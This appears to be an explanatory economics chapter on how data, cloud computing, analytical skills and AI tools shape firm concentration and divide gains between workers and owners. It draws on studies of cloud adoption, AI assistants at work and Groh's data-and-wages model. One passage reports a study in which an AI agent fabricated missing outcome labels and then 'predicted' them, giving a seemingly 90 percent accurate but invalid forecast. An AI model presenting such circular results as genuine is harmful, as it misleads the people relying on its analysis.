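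### Data for training AI models

Since about 2020, the debate about data has also covered *language models*, the software behind chatbots, which learns from very large amounts of text. Developers have used much of the good text on the public internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by international experts, puts the supply at about 10 trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and notes that some training sets are close to that size. *RePro* (2025), a paper on recycling web pages, argues that high-quality text has replaced computing power as the main limit. Developers discard much of the text they collect as too low in quality, and the paper proposes using a model to rewrite some of it.

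Developers can also buy text. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) lists 78 deals between 2020 and 2025, in a fairly concentrated market. In 2024, for example, Google agreed to pay Reddit, a discussion website, $60 million, according to a news report cited in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026). Most of the 78 deals were not exclusive, so the owner could still sell the same data to others. One developer's use of a text doesn't stop another from using it, so a publisher can earn more by selling the same archive to several developers, and a buyer has to pay extra to be the only one. The publisher News Corp got a higher price from OpenAI for an exclusive arrangement, with part of the payment in credit for using OpenAI's models.

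A small developer can therefore usually license the same text as a large one. But the seller often charges a fixed fee, and $60 million is a much heavier burden for a company with a million users than for one with a billion. A single writer has little bargaining power, because removing one work from a huge collection barely changes the model. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) makes this point and argues that access to the whole collection is what matters.

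A third option is *synthetic data*, text written by one model and used to train another. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes how developers now use models to produce instructions, dialogues and whole training collections for later models. But training one model after another on synthetic text can make the rarest material disappear, which researchers call *model collapse*. Suppose one recipe in 10,000 is for a particular regional soup and a model writes 5,000 recipes in the same proportions. There is about a 60 percent chance that none of them is for that soup, in which case a model trained only on them would have no examples of it. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) concludes that synthetic text should stay close to human sources.

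Mixing human and synthetic text works better. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that some kinds of synthetic text made training much faster, and that the best share for rephrased human text was about 30 percent. Larger models did not necessarily write better training text than fairly small ones with about 8 billion *parameters* (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). This helps smaller developers, because small models are cheap to run.

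In mathematics and programming, developers can depend less on human text. A model can generate many solutions, software can check them, and the developer can train the next model on the correct ones. In subjects where answers are harder to check, developers pay experts to write examples. Mercor, which connects these experts with AI developers, had reached $450 million in annualized revenue by late 2025. Neither method requires customers, so a well-funded newcomer can get this data without first going through the feedback loop.

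## Storage and computing power

A newcomer that can buy data, or pay experts to write it, still needs machines to store and process it. These cost a lot to set up and little to use. Once a retailer has installed a server and a forecasting program, it pays almost nothing extra to forecast one more product, so its average cost per forecast falls as it grows. For most of the history of computing, a small firm had to pay the whole setup cost or do without. Since the mid-2000s, it has also been able to use *cloud computing*, which means renting storage, processing or software over the internet from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft.

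### Owning or renting

Suppose that a chain of bakeries wants to forecast how much bread each shop will sell. Its own system would cost $18,000 a year for the machines, the room and part of a technician's pay. Electricity would add 2 cents per *processor-hour*, which is one processor working for one hour. A cloud provider charges 20 cents per processor-hour and nothing up front. Owning saves 18 cents an hour, so the two options cost the same at

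18,000 / (0.20 − 0.02) = 100,000 processor-hours a year.

| Processor-hours a year | Cost of renting | Cost of owning | Owner's cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $1,000 | $18,100 | $3.62 |
| 100,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $0.20 |
| 250,000 | $50,000 | $23,000 | $0.09 |

Renting removes most of the barrier for the smallest chain, which would otherwise pay 18 times as much. The large chain still has an advantage, since it pays 9 cents an hour for computing and the small one pays 20.

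Custom software favors large chains even more, because a chain can use the same program however many shops it has. If the forecasting program costs $500,000 to write, a chain with ten shops pays $50,000 per shop and a chain with a thousand pays $500 per shop. A small chain can avoid this cost only if somebody else sells a program that suits bakeries.

### Why larger firms use more computing

Large French firms spend a larger share of their budgets on information technology (IT) than small ones do. If IT were only a fixed cost, that share would fall as firms grew. Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard (2024), in *Information Technology and Returns to Scale*, studied French firms' investment in hardware and software from 1995 to 2007. Within the same industry, larger firms used more IT relative to their labor and other equipment. The pattern held from firms with a few workers up to multinationals with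 thousands.

Lashkari and colleagues explain this by arguing that organizations become harder to coordinate as they grow, and that IT offsets some of the difficulty. The owner of one bakery can see what is on the shelf, but the head office of 300 bakeries needs a system that connects stock, orders and accounts. To check that growth leads firms to use more IT, and not only that IT helps firms grow, the researchers looked at exporters whose foreign markets happened to expand. As those firms grew, they used more IT relative to their other inputs.

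Cheaper computing helps large firms more than small ones. Suppose that IT makes up 6 percent of a large firm's costs and 2 percent of a small firm's. If the price of IT halves and neither firm changes what it buys, the large firm's costs fall by 3 percent and the small firm's by 1 percent. The large firm can then cut its prices and take customers from the small one.

The price of computing equipment in France fell by more than half relative to other equipment between 1990 and 2015. Lashkari and colleagues put the fall up to 2007 into a model of the French economy, which reproduced about half of the rise in the share of sales going to the top 1 percent and top 5 percent of firms in each industry. When they assumed that large and small firms demand IT in the same proportion, the model reproduced only about a quarter of the rise. The model in their earlier draft, from 2019, also predicted that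 far fewer new firms would enter. These results show what cheaper IT could have done on its own, because the model compares two settled states of the economy and leaves out whatever else changed between 1990 and 2007.

*Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* (Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more specific mechanism for the United States, in which a firm works out how its best branch operates, writes the routine into software and installs that software in its other branches. One example is the pharmacy chain CVS, which used IT to run thousands of locations consistently.

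A study of about 5,000 firms from 2004 to 2013 found that those spending 1 percent more on IT per worker had about 0.1 percent higher sales. The firms were mostly big, with average sales of more than $1 billion. The gain grew with firm size and was clearly above zero only for the larger firms. Employment also rose at first, but the effect disappeared in comparisons over three years or more.

Successful firms may have more money to spend on computers. To get around this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the share of each industry's workers who work sitting down, since industries with many desk workers adopt computers earlier. This raised the estimated gain in sales from 0.1 to 0.65 percent. Such a large increase is a reason for caution, because industries with many desk workers, such as finance, differ from others in many ways besides their use of computers.

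They then compared 815 industries, using an index of concentration that adds up the squares of firms' market shares. In industries that doubled their IT spending, the index rose by about 6 percent more than in industries whose spending did not change, a modest effect. Concentration of employment rose by about as much as concentration of sales, which fits poorly with a theory in which IT lets firms sell more without hiring proportionally more workers.

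The kind of IT a firm has may matter more than the amount. Bessen (2017), in *Industry Concentration and Information Technology*, found a strong link between concentration in the United States and *proprietary* IT, systems a firm keeps for itself, and attributed much of the rise in concentration since 1980 to these systems. For example, a competitor can rent the same servers as Walmart but not its supply software.

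The link between IT and firm size has also changed direction. In 1994 Brynjolfsson and others reported in *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* that industries investing more in IT tended to have smaller firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now attribute the change to the order in which costs fell. In the 1980s computers made it easier to buy from outside suppliers, so firms shrank. Later, integrated software made it easier to run a large organization from the center, so firms grew. Cloud computing could reverse the link again if it reduces small firms' costs faster than large firms'.

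### A century of concentration

U.S. corporate concentration was rising long before companies began selling cloud storage. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses a century of data on the sizes of U.S. businesses and finds a persistent rise throughout. According to a summary from Chicago Booth, Ma's business school, the largest 0.1 percent of companies held 47 percent of corporate assets in the 1930s and hold 88 percent now.

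Data may have influenced where concentration rose after the 1970s, but it cannot have started the trend, which began before computers. Until the 1970s concentration rose fastest in manufacturing and mining, where steel mills and mines have high fixed costs. Since then it has risen faster in services, retail and wholesale. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list these three among the sectors where IT spending and concentration both rose sharply. The timing is consistent with an effect of data, but other changes since the 1970s, such as looser merger policy, could also have favored large retailers.

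The share of assets is also different from the market shares that matter to customers. The same 88 percent could describe an economy with one giant company in each industry or one with ten competing in each.

### Renting and young firms

New firms have another reason to rent: they don't know how much computing they will need. Suppose a new bakery chain is equally likely to need 150,000 or 10,000 processor-hours next year. At the prices above, renting would cost $30,000 or $2,000, an average of $16,000. Owning would cost $21,000 or $18,200, an average of $19,600. Renting is cheaper on average, and if the chain does well, it can still buy its own machines a year later.

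The choice between owning and outsourcing IT matters for new U.S. businesses, about half of which fail within five years. *Economies Before Scale* (Jin and McElheran, 2025) compared the two at about 26,000 U.S. manufacturing plants a year from 2006 to 2014. Outsourced IT includes cloud services and older kinds of contract. Among plants up to five years old, those that spent twice as much on outsourced IT produced about 0.5 percent more from the same inputs. Older plants gained nothing on average.

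Young plants that spent about 2.7 times as much on outsourced IT were 4.9 percent less likely to close, which would lower the average closure rate from 14.7 to about 14 percent, though the statistical evidence for this is fairly weak. Young plants with 2.7 times as much IT equipment of their own were 4.6 percent more likely to close, while older plants with more of their own IT equipment were 10 percent less likely to close.

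Jin and McElheran could not separate cloud services from other outsourcing, but the gains from renting appeared only after 2009, about when large-scale cloud services became widely available to businesses. Renting helped most in industries where demand was hard to predict. Plants that were likely to have trouble borrowing gained no more than others, which suggests that flexibility mattered more than saving money.

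Flexibility is useful to large firms too. In the same study, an existing company's new plants gained from outsourced IT when they opened in an industry new to the company. A large firm can therefore use rented computers to enter a small firm's market.

The strongest evidence for small firms comes from Britain. In *Cloud Computing and Firm Growth*, DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis (2025) studied 8,251 firms between 2008 and 2015, while the country was installing fiber broadband. Cloud services work poorly on a slow connection, and fiber speeds fall with distance from the telephone exchange. The cloud could therefore be less useful to one firm than to a similar firm a kilometer closer to the exchange.

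Among firms that were ten years old or younger in 2008, using the cloud raised employment by 14.3 percent a year and sales by 15.9 percent a year. Older firms did not grow, and they closed more of their branches. Those that adopted the cloud cut their own IT investment per worker by nearly half.

A workforce growing 14.3 percent a year would be about two and a half times as large after seven years. The average young firm had fewer than 20 employees, so it would add a few dozen jobs at most. The estimate applies to firms that adopted the cloud because fast broadband arrived, and these firms probably had more to gain than most. Fast broadband could also have helped young firms in other ways, but DeStefano and colleagues found little sign that it led to more online sales, staff training in IT or data sharing with suppliers.

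In Britain, 17 percent of young firms used the cloud, compared with 24 percent of older firms. In the United States, by contrast, the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research reported that the cloud appealed especially to small, young firms, although larger and older firms had usually been the first to adopt earlier technologies. These findings may differ partly because the surveys counted different things at different times.

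*Cloud technologies, firm growth and industry concentration* (2024) found that French firms using the cloud grew faster and that the link was stronger for smaller firms. The extra benefit for small firms came entirely from renting finished software, such as an accounting program, rather than raw storage and processing power. Even rented software favored small firms only if they already had computing skills, which many lack.

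### Who owns the rented machines

Renting can help small firms while making the owners of the machines richer. In the bakery example, a provider that uses its machines heavily spends about 9 cents on each hour of computing that it sells for 20 cents. Competition would push the price down toward the cost, but there are few large providers. In July 2025, after investigating the cloud market, the United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority estimated that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30 to 40 percent of British customers' spending on cloud infrastructure, with Google a distant third. It found that competition was not working well, partly because customers have trouble moving their data and software to another provider. European Union law now requires providers to make this easier.

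So bakeries could become less concentrated while cloud computing becomes more concentrated. *Cloud technologies, firm growth and industry concentration* finds that French industries that used the cloud more were less concentrated, but presents this only as a correlation. If both changes happened, the baker's family would do better than before and Amazon's shareholders would do better still. Whether the gap between them widened would depend on how much of the baker's extra income went on rent, which none of these studies measured.

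Artificial intelligence (AI) requires far more machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists about 500 large computer systems for AI. Companies owned 40 percent of the computing power on the list in 2019 and 80 percent by early 2025, with governments and universities holding most of the rest. About three-quarters of the computing power was in the United States. The list covers only part of the world's capacity, and owners keep some systems secret, but the shift toward company ownership is large enough that its direction is probably right. The biggest system, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 chips, and its hardware alone cost about $7 billion.

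Almost no newcomer can afford to train a leading model from scratch, which takes many thousands of chips at the same time. A small developer can, however, adapt an existing model on a few rented chips. Even some leading developers rent computing power. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses data centers that belong to Amazon and Google. Both companies also own shares in Anthropic, so they profit from AI as investors as well as by renting out computing power.

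### Memory chips and cheap phones

Many people can use the same data at once, but a memory chip in a data center cannot also be in a phone. Chip factories take years to build, so when data centers order more memory, less is left for everyone else and the price rises. The market research firm IDC says supply agreements and advance orders for AI now take about half of the available capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026).

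IDC expects the average price of a smartphone to rise by about 29 percent in 2026, and shipments of both phones and personal computers to fall by about 14 percent. It expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, about two-thirds fewer than the 533 million shipped in 2025.

Higher memory prices affect cheap phones most because memory is a larger part of what they cost. If the price of a phone rises by $30 to cover its memory, a $150 phone becomes 20 percent more expensive and a $1,000 phone 3 percent. Makers of cheap phones also earn little on each one, so they have to pass the increase on to buyers or stop making the phone.

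Not everyone who would have bought one of the missing 353 million phones will go without. If every phone became 29 percent more expensive, a $160 phone would cost $206 and drop out of the count, though shops would still sell it. Some buyers will pay the difference, and others will keep an old phone for another year or buy a used one. The added demand will probably make used phones more expensive too.

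The poorest buyers have the fewest of these options. Many live in countries where a cheap phone is the only computer in the home, as it is for some low-income families in the United States and Europe. When prices rise, such a family may keep using a phone that has a cracked screen or is too old to run the bank's app, or several people may share one device to apply for jobs and do homework. IDC's forecast does not break buyers down by income, so the size of this effect is unknown.

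The shortage also affects the choice between owning and renting. Higher memory prices raise the fixed cost of a firm's own system. In the bakery example, an increase from $18,000 to $22,500 a year would move the break-even point from 100,000 to 125,000 processor-hours. Cloud providers pay more for memory too, but the largest can sign supply agreements years ahead, while a small firm that buys a server or a few laptops pays the current retail price.

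## People who can analyze data

A firm with plenty of data and rented computers still needs people who can turn records into forecasts. The software is often free. Hadoop, which spreads the processing of very large data sets over many ordinary computers, was free when U.S. companies began using it in the late 2000s. *Big Data Investment, Skills, and Firm Value* (Tambe, 2016) reports that one of the main expenses was hiring people who could install and maintain it. Sears, a department store chain, had trouble finding them at first. It eventually used Hadoop to run a weekly marketing analysis for its loyalty club, which had previously taken six weeks.

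Data and analytical skill are complements, meaning each is worth more to a firm that already has plenty of the other. A firm with no analysts cannot make up for the lack by collecting more records, and a good analyst can do little with poor records.

### Two bakery chains and a few analysts

Two hypothetical bakery chains have equal sales. One has a loyalty app and five years of hourly sales records for each shop, while the other has kept only daily totals. An analyst can help either chain throw away less bread, and the first one a chain hires helps the most. The table gives invented figures for the yearly savings.

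| | Chain with hourly records | Chain with daily totals |
|---|---|---|
| First analyst | $300,000 | $90,000 |
| Second analyst | $150,000 | $40,000 |
| Third analyst | $80,000 | $15,000 |

If only two analysts are looking for work, the chain with hourly records will hire both, because the second saves it $150,000 and the chain with daily totals would pay no more than $90,000. Assuming that analysts with the same skills earn the same, each will earn between $90,000 and $150,000. When a third analyst arrives, the chain with daily totals can hire one, because the other chain would pay only $80,000 for a third. Pay for all three then falls to between $80,000 and $90,000.

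Analysts' pay also depends on how many employers have good data. If a second chain had hourly records, two analysts could each earn at least $150,000. With only one such chain, they may earn little more than $90,000, and the chain keeps most of the money they save it. A few dominant holders of data could therefore attract most of the specialists while paying them far less than their work is worth.

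### Where the skills were

Tambe tested whether investment in Hadoop raised productivity more in places where the skills were common. Because the software was free, he could not track purchases, so he counted employees who listed Hadoop among their skills on LinkedIn. From 2006 to 2011, firms that invested in Hadoop had about 3 percent faster productivity growth if they already had a lot of data and were near other firms investing in it. He found no measurable gain for firms that did not meet both conditions.

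A firm benefits from having other Hadoop users nearby because it can hire people who learned the system at another company. More than 30 percent of workers with Hadoop skills were in Silicon Valley, which had only 4 percent of U.S. IT jobs. For older database software, which many more people knew how to use, location made no difference. Tambe expected the location advantage for Hadoop to fade too once universities taught it. His results are correlational, so firms in Silicon Valley may have grown faster for other reasons.

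### Firms that hired AI specialists

The same idea, measuring a technology by the people who know how to use it, allowed Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, to study AI investment across U.S. industries. They had 180 million job advertisements and the job histories of 535 million people. They identified AI specialists in three steps:

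1. They scored each skill in the advertisements by how often it appeared alongside machine learning, computer vision or natural language processing (software that handles human language).
2. They averaged these scores over the skills each advertisement required, to check that the highest-scoring jobs really were AI jobs.
3. They looked for the highest-scoring skills in people's résumés, and counted anyone who had used one in a job as an AI worker in that job.

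The share of AI workers grew more than sevenfold between 2010 and 2018. Babina and colleagues compared AI investment, measured by the share of AI workers, at 1,052 listed companies outside the technology sector. When a company's share rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the companies differed) more than another's, its sales grew about 19.5 percent more over the eight years, or roughly 2 percent more a year. Its employment grew 18 percent more and its market value 22 percent more.

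The gains went to companies that were already large:

| Size of company in 2010, within its sector | Extra sales growth, 2010–2018 |
|---|---|
| Smallest third | None |
| Middle third | 18% |
| Largest third | 20% |

Larger companies also invested more in AI. A company with eight times the sales of another increased its share of AI workers by about a quarter of a standard deviation more, and companies with a lot of cash hired faster. Industries that invested more in AI became somewhat more concentrated, though the evidence is weaker. Even the "smallest third" are listed companies with at least 20 U.S. employees, so the study leaves out most small businesses.

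Companies that were going to grow anyway may have had more money for specialists. To address this, Babina and colleagues compared companies by their earlier ties to universities. AI graduates were scarce in the 2010s, and many came from universities already strong in AI research, such as Carnegie Mellon. Before 2010 few companies wanted them, so a manufacturer that recruited at Carnegie Mellon did so for other reasons, perhaps because its chief executive had studied there. When demand for AI skills rose, that manufacturer had an easier time hiring. Companies with these ties did not grow faster before 2010, but they did afterward. This method gives an even larger estimate, about 32 percent more sales, though it is too imprecise to rule out the original 19.5 percent.

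Companies with old ties to a university were therefore more likely to get the specialists. Three-quarters of the universities strong in AI research were outside the top 20 in the *U.S. News & World Report* ranking.

Companies that invested in AI grew by selling more kinds of products, not by selling more per worker. Each standard deviation of investment came with about 13 percent more trademarks and 23 percent more product patents. Workers gained from the additional jobs, but there is no sign that each worker produced more, which would have been a reason to raise pay. Babina and colleagues did not study pay. Their data ends in 2018, when using AI usually meant employing people to build a model. Many companies now rent a finished model, so company size may matter less.

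### When prediction paid in factories

For smaller workplaces, the best evidence comes from a mandatory U.S. Census Bureau survey of more than 30,000 manufacturing plants. *The Power of Prediction* (Brynjolfsson, Jin and McElheran, 2021) found that plants using predictive analytics were about 1.5 percent more productive than similar plants that did not. For the average plant, that meant about $464,000 in extra sales a year.

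Almost all of this gain went to plants that met at least one of three conditions:

- **A lot of IT equipment.** Analytics raised productivity by about 4.1 percent at the plants with the most computers and software.
- **An educated workforce.** The gain was about 2.9 percent at plants in the top quarter for the share of workers with a bachelor's degree.
- **Steady production.** The gain was about 3.1 percent at plants designed for a continuous flow of similar goods. A paper mill's past output is a good guide to next week's, while a workshop that makes a different part for each order has fewer patterns to learn from.

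At other plants, the gain was indistinguishable from zero. Few plants can change their production design, and less than 1 percent a year switched to continuous flow.

Productive plants may be more likely to try new software, so the researchers also looked at plants that have to collect some data, for example on emissions, because of government rules. These plants used analytics more, and the extra use was associated with higher productivity. Productivity also rose after plants adopted analytics and not before, which is consistent with analytics causing the gains. Plants that adopted between 2010 and 2015 had caught up with earlier adopters by 2016.

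In manufacturing, a lack of educated workers did lasting harm, while a late start did little. If the plants share any of their gains through pay, much of the money will go to workplaces whose employees already have more education than most factory workers.

### Tools that help beginners

Until recently, new computer technology mostly helped people who were already skilled, but chatbots and similar AI tools may work differently. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant solved 15 percent more problems per hour on average, but the most experienced and skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

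The gain was about 30 percent among less experienced and less skilled agents. Leigh (2026) notes in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* that agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not. The assistant had learned from millions of past conversations, including those of the company's best agents.

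The support company has data on how its best agents solve problems and can use it to pass some of their skill on to beginners, even after those agents leave. Beginners benefit as long as the company keeps hiring them.

A study of one support center cannot show much about education, because the workers there tend to have similar schooling. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,174 adults in Argentina, some with little or no education beyond high school and others who had finished at least half of a degree. Each read several sources about a business problem and wrote a reply to a boss, and a random half could use an AI assistant. The more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated group without the assistant, and 0.14 higher with it.

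The participants then answered questions about the problem without AI. Those who had used the assistant did no worse than the others, and the less educated ones did slightly better. But among those who had used it, the more educated were again ahead, by 0.20 standard deviations. They had also written more detailed requests to the assistant. Across both groups, heavy AI users did well on the original task even with little effort, but they did much better on the follow-up questions only if they had also worked hard.

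### Data analysis by non-specialists

In spring 2024, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested whether AI could help management consultants do the work of data scientists, as described in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*. The 487 participants worked for Boston Consulting Group, and most had little or no programming experience. Half could use ChatGPT with GPT-4, and the rest could use ordinary websites. The researchers chose tasks that GPT-4 could not complete alone, and compared the consultants' results with those of 44 of the firm's data scientists, who worked without AI.

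| Task | Points behind data scientists, without ChatGPT | Points behind, with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and summarizing data with code | 63 | 14 |
| Judging a statistical analysis | 32 | 12 |
| Predicting soccer results | 43 | 26 |

When the consultants later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, those who had used it did no better than the others, so using it had not taught them the skill. They were also worse at guessing which problems ChatGPT could solve.

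*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports more mixed results from an experiment with 143 employees of the Central Bank of Ireland. Staff who used an AI tool to answer questions about long insurance documents scored 17 percent higher and finished in about a third less time. Those who used one to analyze a table of insurance data scored 12 percent lower than colleagues with a spreadsheet and were no faster. The tools ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so the lower scores may not recur with newer ones.

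Newer tools can do much more of an analysis on their own, which makes mistakes harder to notice. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 designers, product managers, engineers and data scientists an AI agent and half an hour for a task that a large U.S. software company had used in hiring. The task was to predict which employees would quit. The data did not record who had quit, and the instructions stated this.

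Working alone, the agent invented the missing information. It marked employees as likely to quit based on factors such as their working hours, then used working hours to predict who was marked. The forecast appeared more than 90 percent accurate, but it only reproduced the rule the agent had used to mark them. A bakery chain could make the same mistake by labeling every shop with low morning sales as failing and then concluding that low morning sales predict failure.

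Of the 20 participants, 11 handed in work with this flaw. People who left more to the agent finished more of the task but were more likely to produce an invalid result. Those with more expertise tended to divide the problem into parts and check the agent's work, and they often ran out of time. Because the sample was so small, the researchers treat these patterns as ideas to test in larger studies. But the mistake was serious, and a manager with no training in statistics would have been unlikely to notice it.

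A company can prevent some of these errors by building its experts' knowledge into the tool. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes AI agents that help employees interpret *A/B tests*, in which a company shows two versions of a product to different groups of customers. One agent took ten minutes to work out that a figure looked wrong because the system was counting it twice on days when the versions changed. Previously, employees had to ask one of the few specialists who knew where to look for such problems. With the agents, anyone could ask, but the agents spread this kind of knowledge faster than they spread expert judgment, and almost half of all requests were just for results.

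The specialists also had to write test questions for the agents, along with the correct answers, and most of the engineering work went into making the results trustworthy. A firm that has never employed a specialist has nobody to do this work.

### Who uses the tools

In these experiments, researchers decided who could use AI. In ordinary workplaces, employers and workers decide, and the effect on inequality can reverse. In the Argentine experiment, AI raised the scores of less educated people by 1.24 standard deviations and those of more educated people by 0.83. If 60 percent of the more educated used AI for such work but only 20 percent of the less educated did, the average gap between the groups would grow from 0.55 to 0.80 standard deviations. The gap would shrink only if the less educated used AI at more than about two-thirds the rate of the more educated (0.83 ÷ 1.24).

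Equal access does not guarantee equal gains either. Cruces and colleagues cite a field experiment in which entrepreneurs in Kenya received business advice from an AI assistant. Average revenue and profits did not change, but businesses that had been doing well gained and those that had been doing badly lost. They also cite a study of more than 160,000 software developers in which the gains went mainly to the experienced ones. Beginners seem to gain most when the task is well defined and the tool's suggestions are usually right, whereas an entrepreneur has to decide which advice to ignore.

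Even if AI made everyone a competent analyst, firms would still have unequal data. Suppose an almost free tool could do the work of three analysts for each of the two bakery chains. Before, the chain with hourly records employed two analysts at, say, $100,000 each and gained $250,000 a year after paying them, while the other chain employed none. With the tool, the first chain saves $530,000 a year and the second $145,000. The second chain is better off than before, but the gap has grown from $250,000 to $385,000, and the two analysts have lost their jobs.

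Something similar may have happened after 2015, when Google released TensorFlow, a free set of machine learning tools that made AI skills easier to acquire. *Engineering value* (2022) finds that the market value of companies that already had assets useful for AI rose by about $11 million for each 1 percent more exposure to AI skills. Their productivity did not change at the time, so investors were probably paying more for what these companies already owned.

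## How the gains are divided between workers and owners

When the bakery chain with hourly records replaces its analysts with a cheap tool, it keeps the money it used to pay them. It is harder to say whether workers in general lose, because better forecasts also change the whole industry's demand for bakers and ovens. In Groh's model of many small firms, workers can gain the most.

### Forecasts, ovens and bakers

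In the model, each firm rents capital before it hires workers, because machines take longer to get than staff. Having data means only that the firm knows how profitable it will be before it rents capital. A firm without data finds out afterward, when it can still change its staff but not its machines.

A firm's revenue is

A × G(K, N)^θ

where

- A is the firm's profitability, which varies randomly from firm to firm;
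- G combines capital, K, and labor, N. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), measures how easily one replaces the other. Below 1 they are complements, and above 1 they are substitutes;
- θ (theta) is between 0 and 1, so each extra unit of output earns less than the last, for example because the firm has to cut its price to sell more.

Workers and capital owners together receive a fixed share θ of total income, and the entrepreneurs who run the firms receive the rest. Data can change total income and how workers and capital owners split their share, but it doesn't change the entrepreneurs' share.

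In an extreme case of complements, a town has 100 bakeries, 100 ovens and 100 bakers, and each oven needs exactly one baker. Only half the bakeries will have customers next month. Without data on which ones, every bakery rents one oven, so fifty ovens stand idle and fifty bakers have no work. These bakers compete for the other fifty jobs, and since they have no alternative in the model, the wage falls to zero. With data, the fifty busy bakeries rent two ovens each and all the bakers have work.

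The table applies Groh's formulas to this town, with θ at 0.8 and workers' share of wages and rents at 60 percent once everyone has data. Total income without data is 100.

| Who receives it | No bakery has data | Every bakery has data |
|---|---|---|
| Bakers | 0 | 84 |
| Oven owners | 80 | 56 |
| Bakery owners | 20 | 35 |
| Total (rounded) | 100 | 174 |

Groh separates two effects. The *output effect* is the rise in total output, which raises both wages and rents. The *relative scarcity effect* depends on which input was short before. Ovens were short in the busy shops because the empty shops held half of them. Data moves ovens to where the customers are. This makes bakers scarcer relative to ovens, which raises wages and lowers rents. Both effects help workers, and Groh proves that the wage rises with every additional firm that gets data whenever σ is 1 or less. In this example, oven owners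 lose more from the relative scarcity effect than they gain from the output effect.

When capital and labor are substitutes, the scarcity effect goes the other way. Suppose a bakery can make bread by machine or by hand. If it has no data and gets unexpectedly busy, it cannot get another machine in time, so it hires more people, which pushes wages up. With data, it rents the machine in advance and has less need to hire. Workers may still gain because total income grows. Groh shows that the wage is higher when every firm has data than when none does, as long as σ is below 1/(1 − θ). With θ at 0.8, that limit is 5, so workers would lose only if capital could replace labor very easily.

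### A single seller of data

So far the number of firms with data has been fixed. Groh then adds one company that sells data at a single price and can serve any number of firms at no cost. A firm will pay up to the amount that data adds to its expected profit, and this amount shrinks as more firms buy. In the oven town, data saves a bakery from paying for idle ovens. Once most other bakeries have data, ovens are cheap, so a bakery loses little on an idle one.

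Suppose each of the 100 bakeries would pay $1,000 for the data if they all bought it, so the seller would collect $100,000. If it sold to only 90, ovens would stay more expensive and each buyer might pay $1,200. The seller would then collect $108,000, so it would gain $8,000 by leaving ten bakeries without data.

A data seller gains from leaving some firms out only if the scarcity effect is strong enough that the price falls steeply as more firms buy. Groh proves that the seller supplies every firm when σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, lies between 1 and 1/(1 − θ), and leaves some out when capital and labor are strong complements or strong substitutes. With strong complements, the wage is lower than it would be if several sellers competed and the price of data fell to zero. With strong substitutes, leaving firms out makes workers better off and capital owners worse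 off.

Groh cites studies that find capital and labor to be complements and concludes that a dominant data seller may hurt workers. But the theorem requires strong complements, and Groh does not calculate how low σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, has to be. An estimate a little below 1 might not be enough. The size of the harm is also uncertain, because the proof for strong complements works by leaving out only a few firms.

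Many data holders do not sell their data. The model of the seller does not cover a retailer that uses its sales records only for its own forecasts, though the earlier result still applies. If capital and labor are complements, the retailer's forecasts do not harm workers, but workers earn less than they could because the retailer's rivals lack data.

### When data does the work itself

Groh's result depends on the assumption that data doesn't change the production technology. A bakery can use data to decide how many ovens to rent, but each oven still needs a baker. The assumption is reasonable for a demand forecast, but less so when software learns from past records to do part of a job, as the customer-support assistant did when it suggested what agents should tell callers.

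The elasticity of substitution may also change, since all of the existing estimates describe the machines of past decades. Most studies put it below 1, but Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) note in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* that one prominent study puts it above 1 and that it is hard to measure. The timing in Groh's model could change as well. A company can rent more computing power within minutes, while hiring a person takes weeks. If AI software can do the work, capital becomes the input that firms adjust at the last moment, the reverse of what the model assumes.

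Groh does show that the wage result holds when data gives firms an imperfect forecast, and when the supply of workers and capital responds to pay and rents.

### Analysts in investment management

In *The Changing Economics of Knowledge Production*, Abis and Veldkamp (2024) estimated what happens when data changes how knowledge is produced. They studied U.S. investment management, an industry whose main product is knowledge about what to buy and sell. Firms do not publish how much data they have, so Abis and Veldkamp inferred it from job advertisements for people who build and maintain data sets. They then compared analysts who use machine learning with analysts who use older statistical methods.

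In their 2021 working paper, Abis and Veldkamp assumed that knowledge equals data raised to a power α, multiplied by labor raised to the power 1 − α. In such a formula, each input's exponent is also its share of income. They put α at 0.816 for the older methods and 0.867 for machine learning. With machine learning, data owners therefore get about 87 percent of the value of the knowledge instead of 82, and analysts get 13 percent instead of 18. That cuts the analysts' share by more than a quarter.

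The number of analysts with the older skills did not fall between 2015 and 2018. The number with machine learning skills rose from 350 to about 4,500, and pay in the sector went up. Workers' share of the income fell, but firms were producing so much more analysis that the smaller share still paid for more people.

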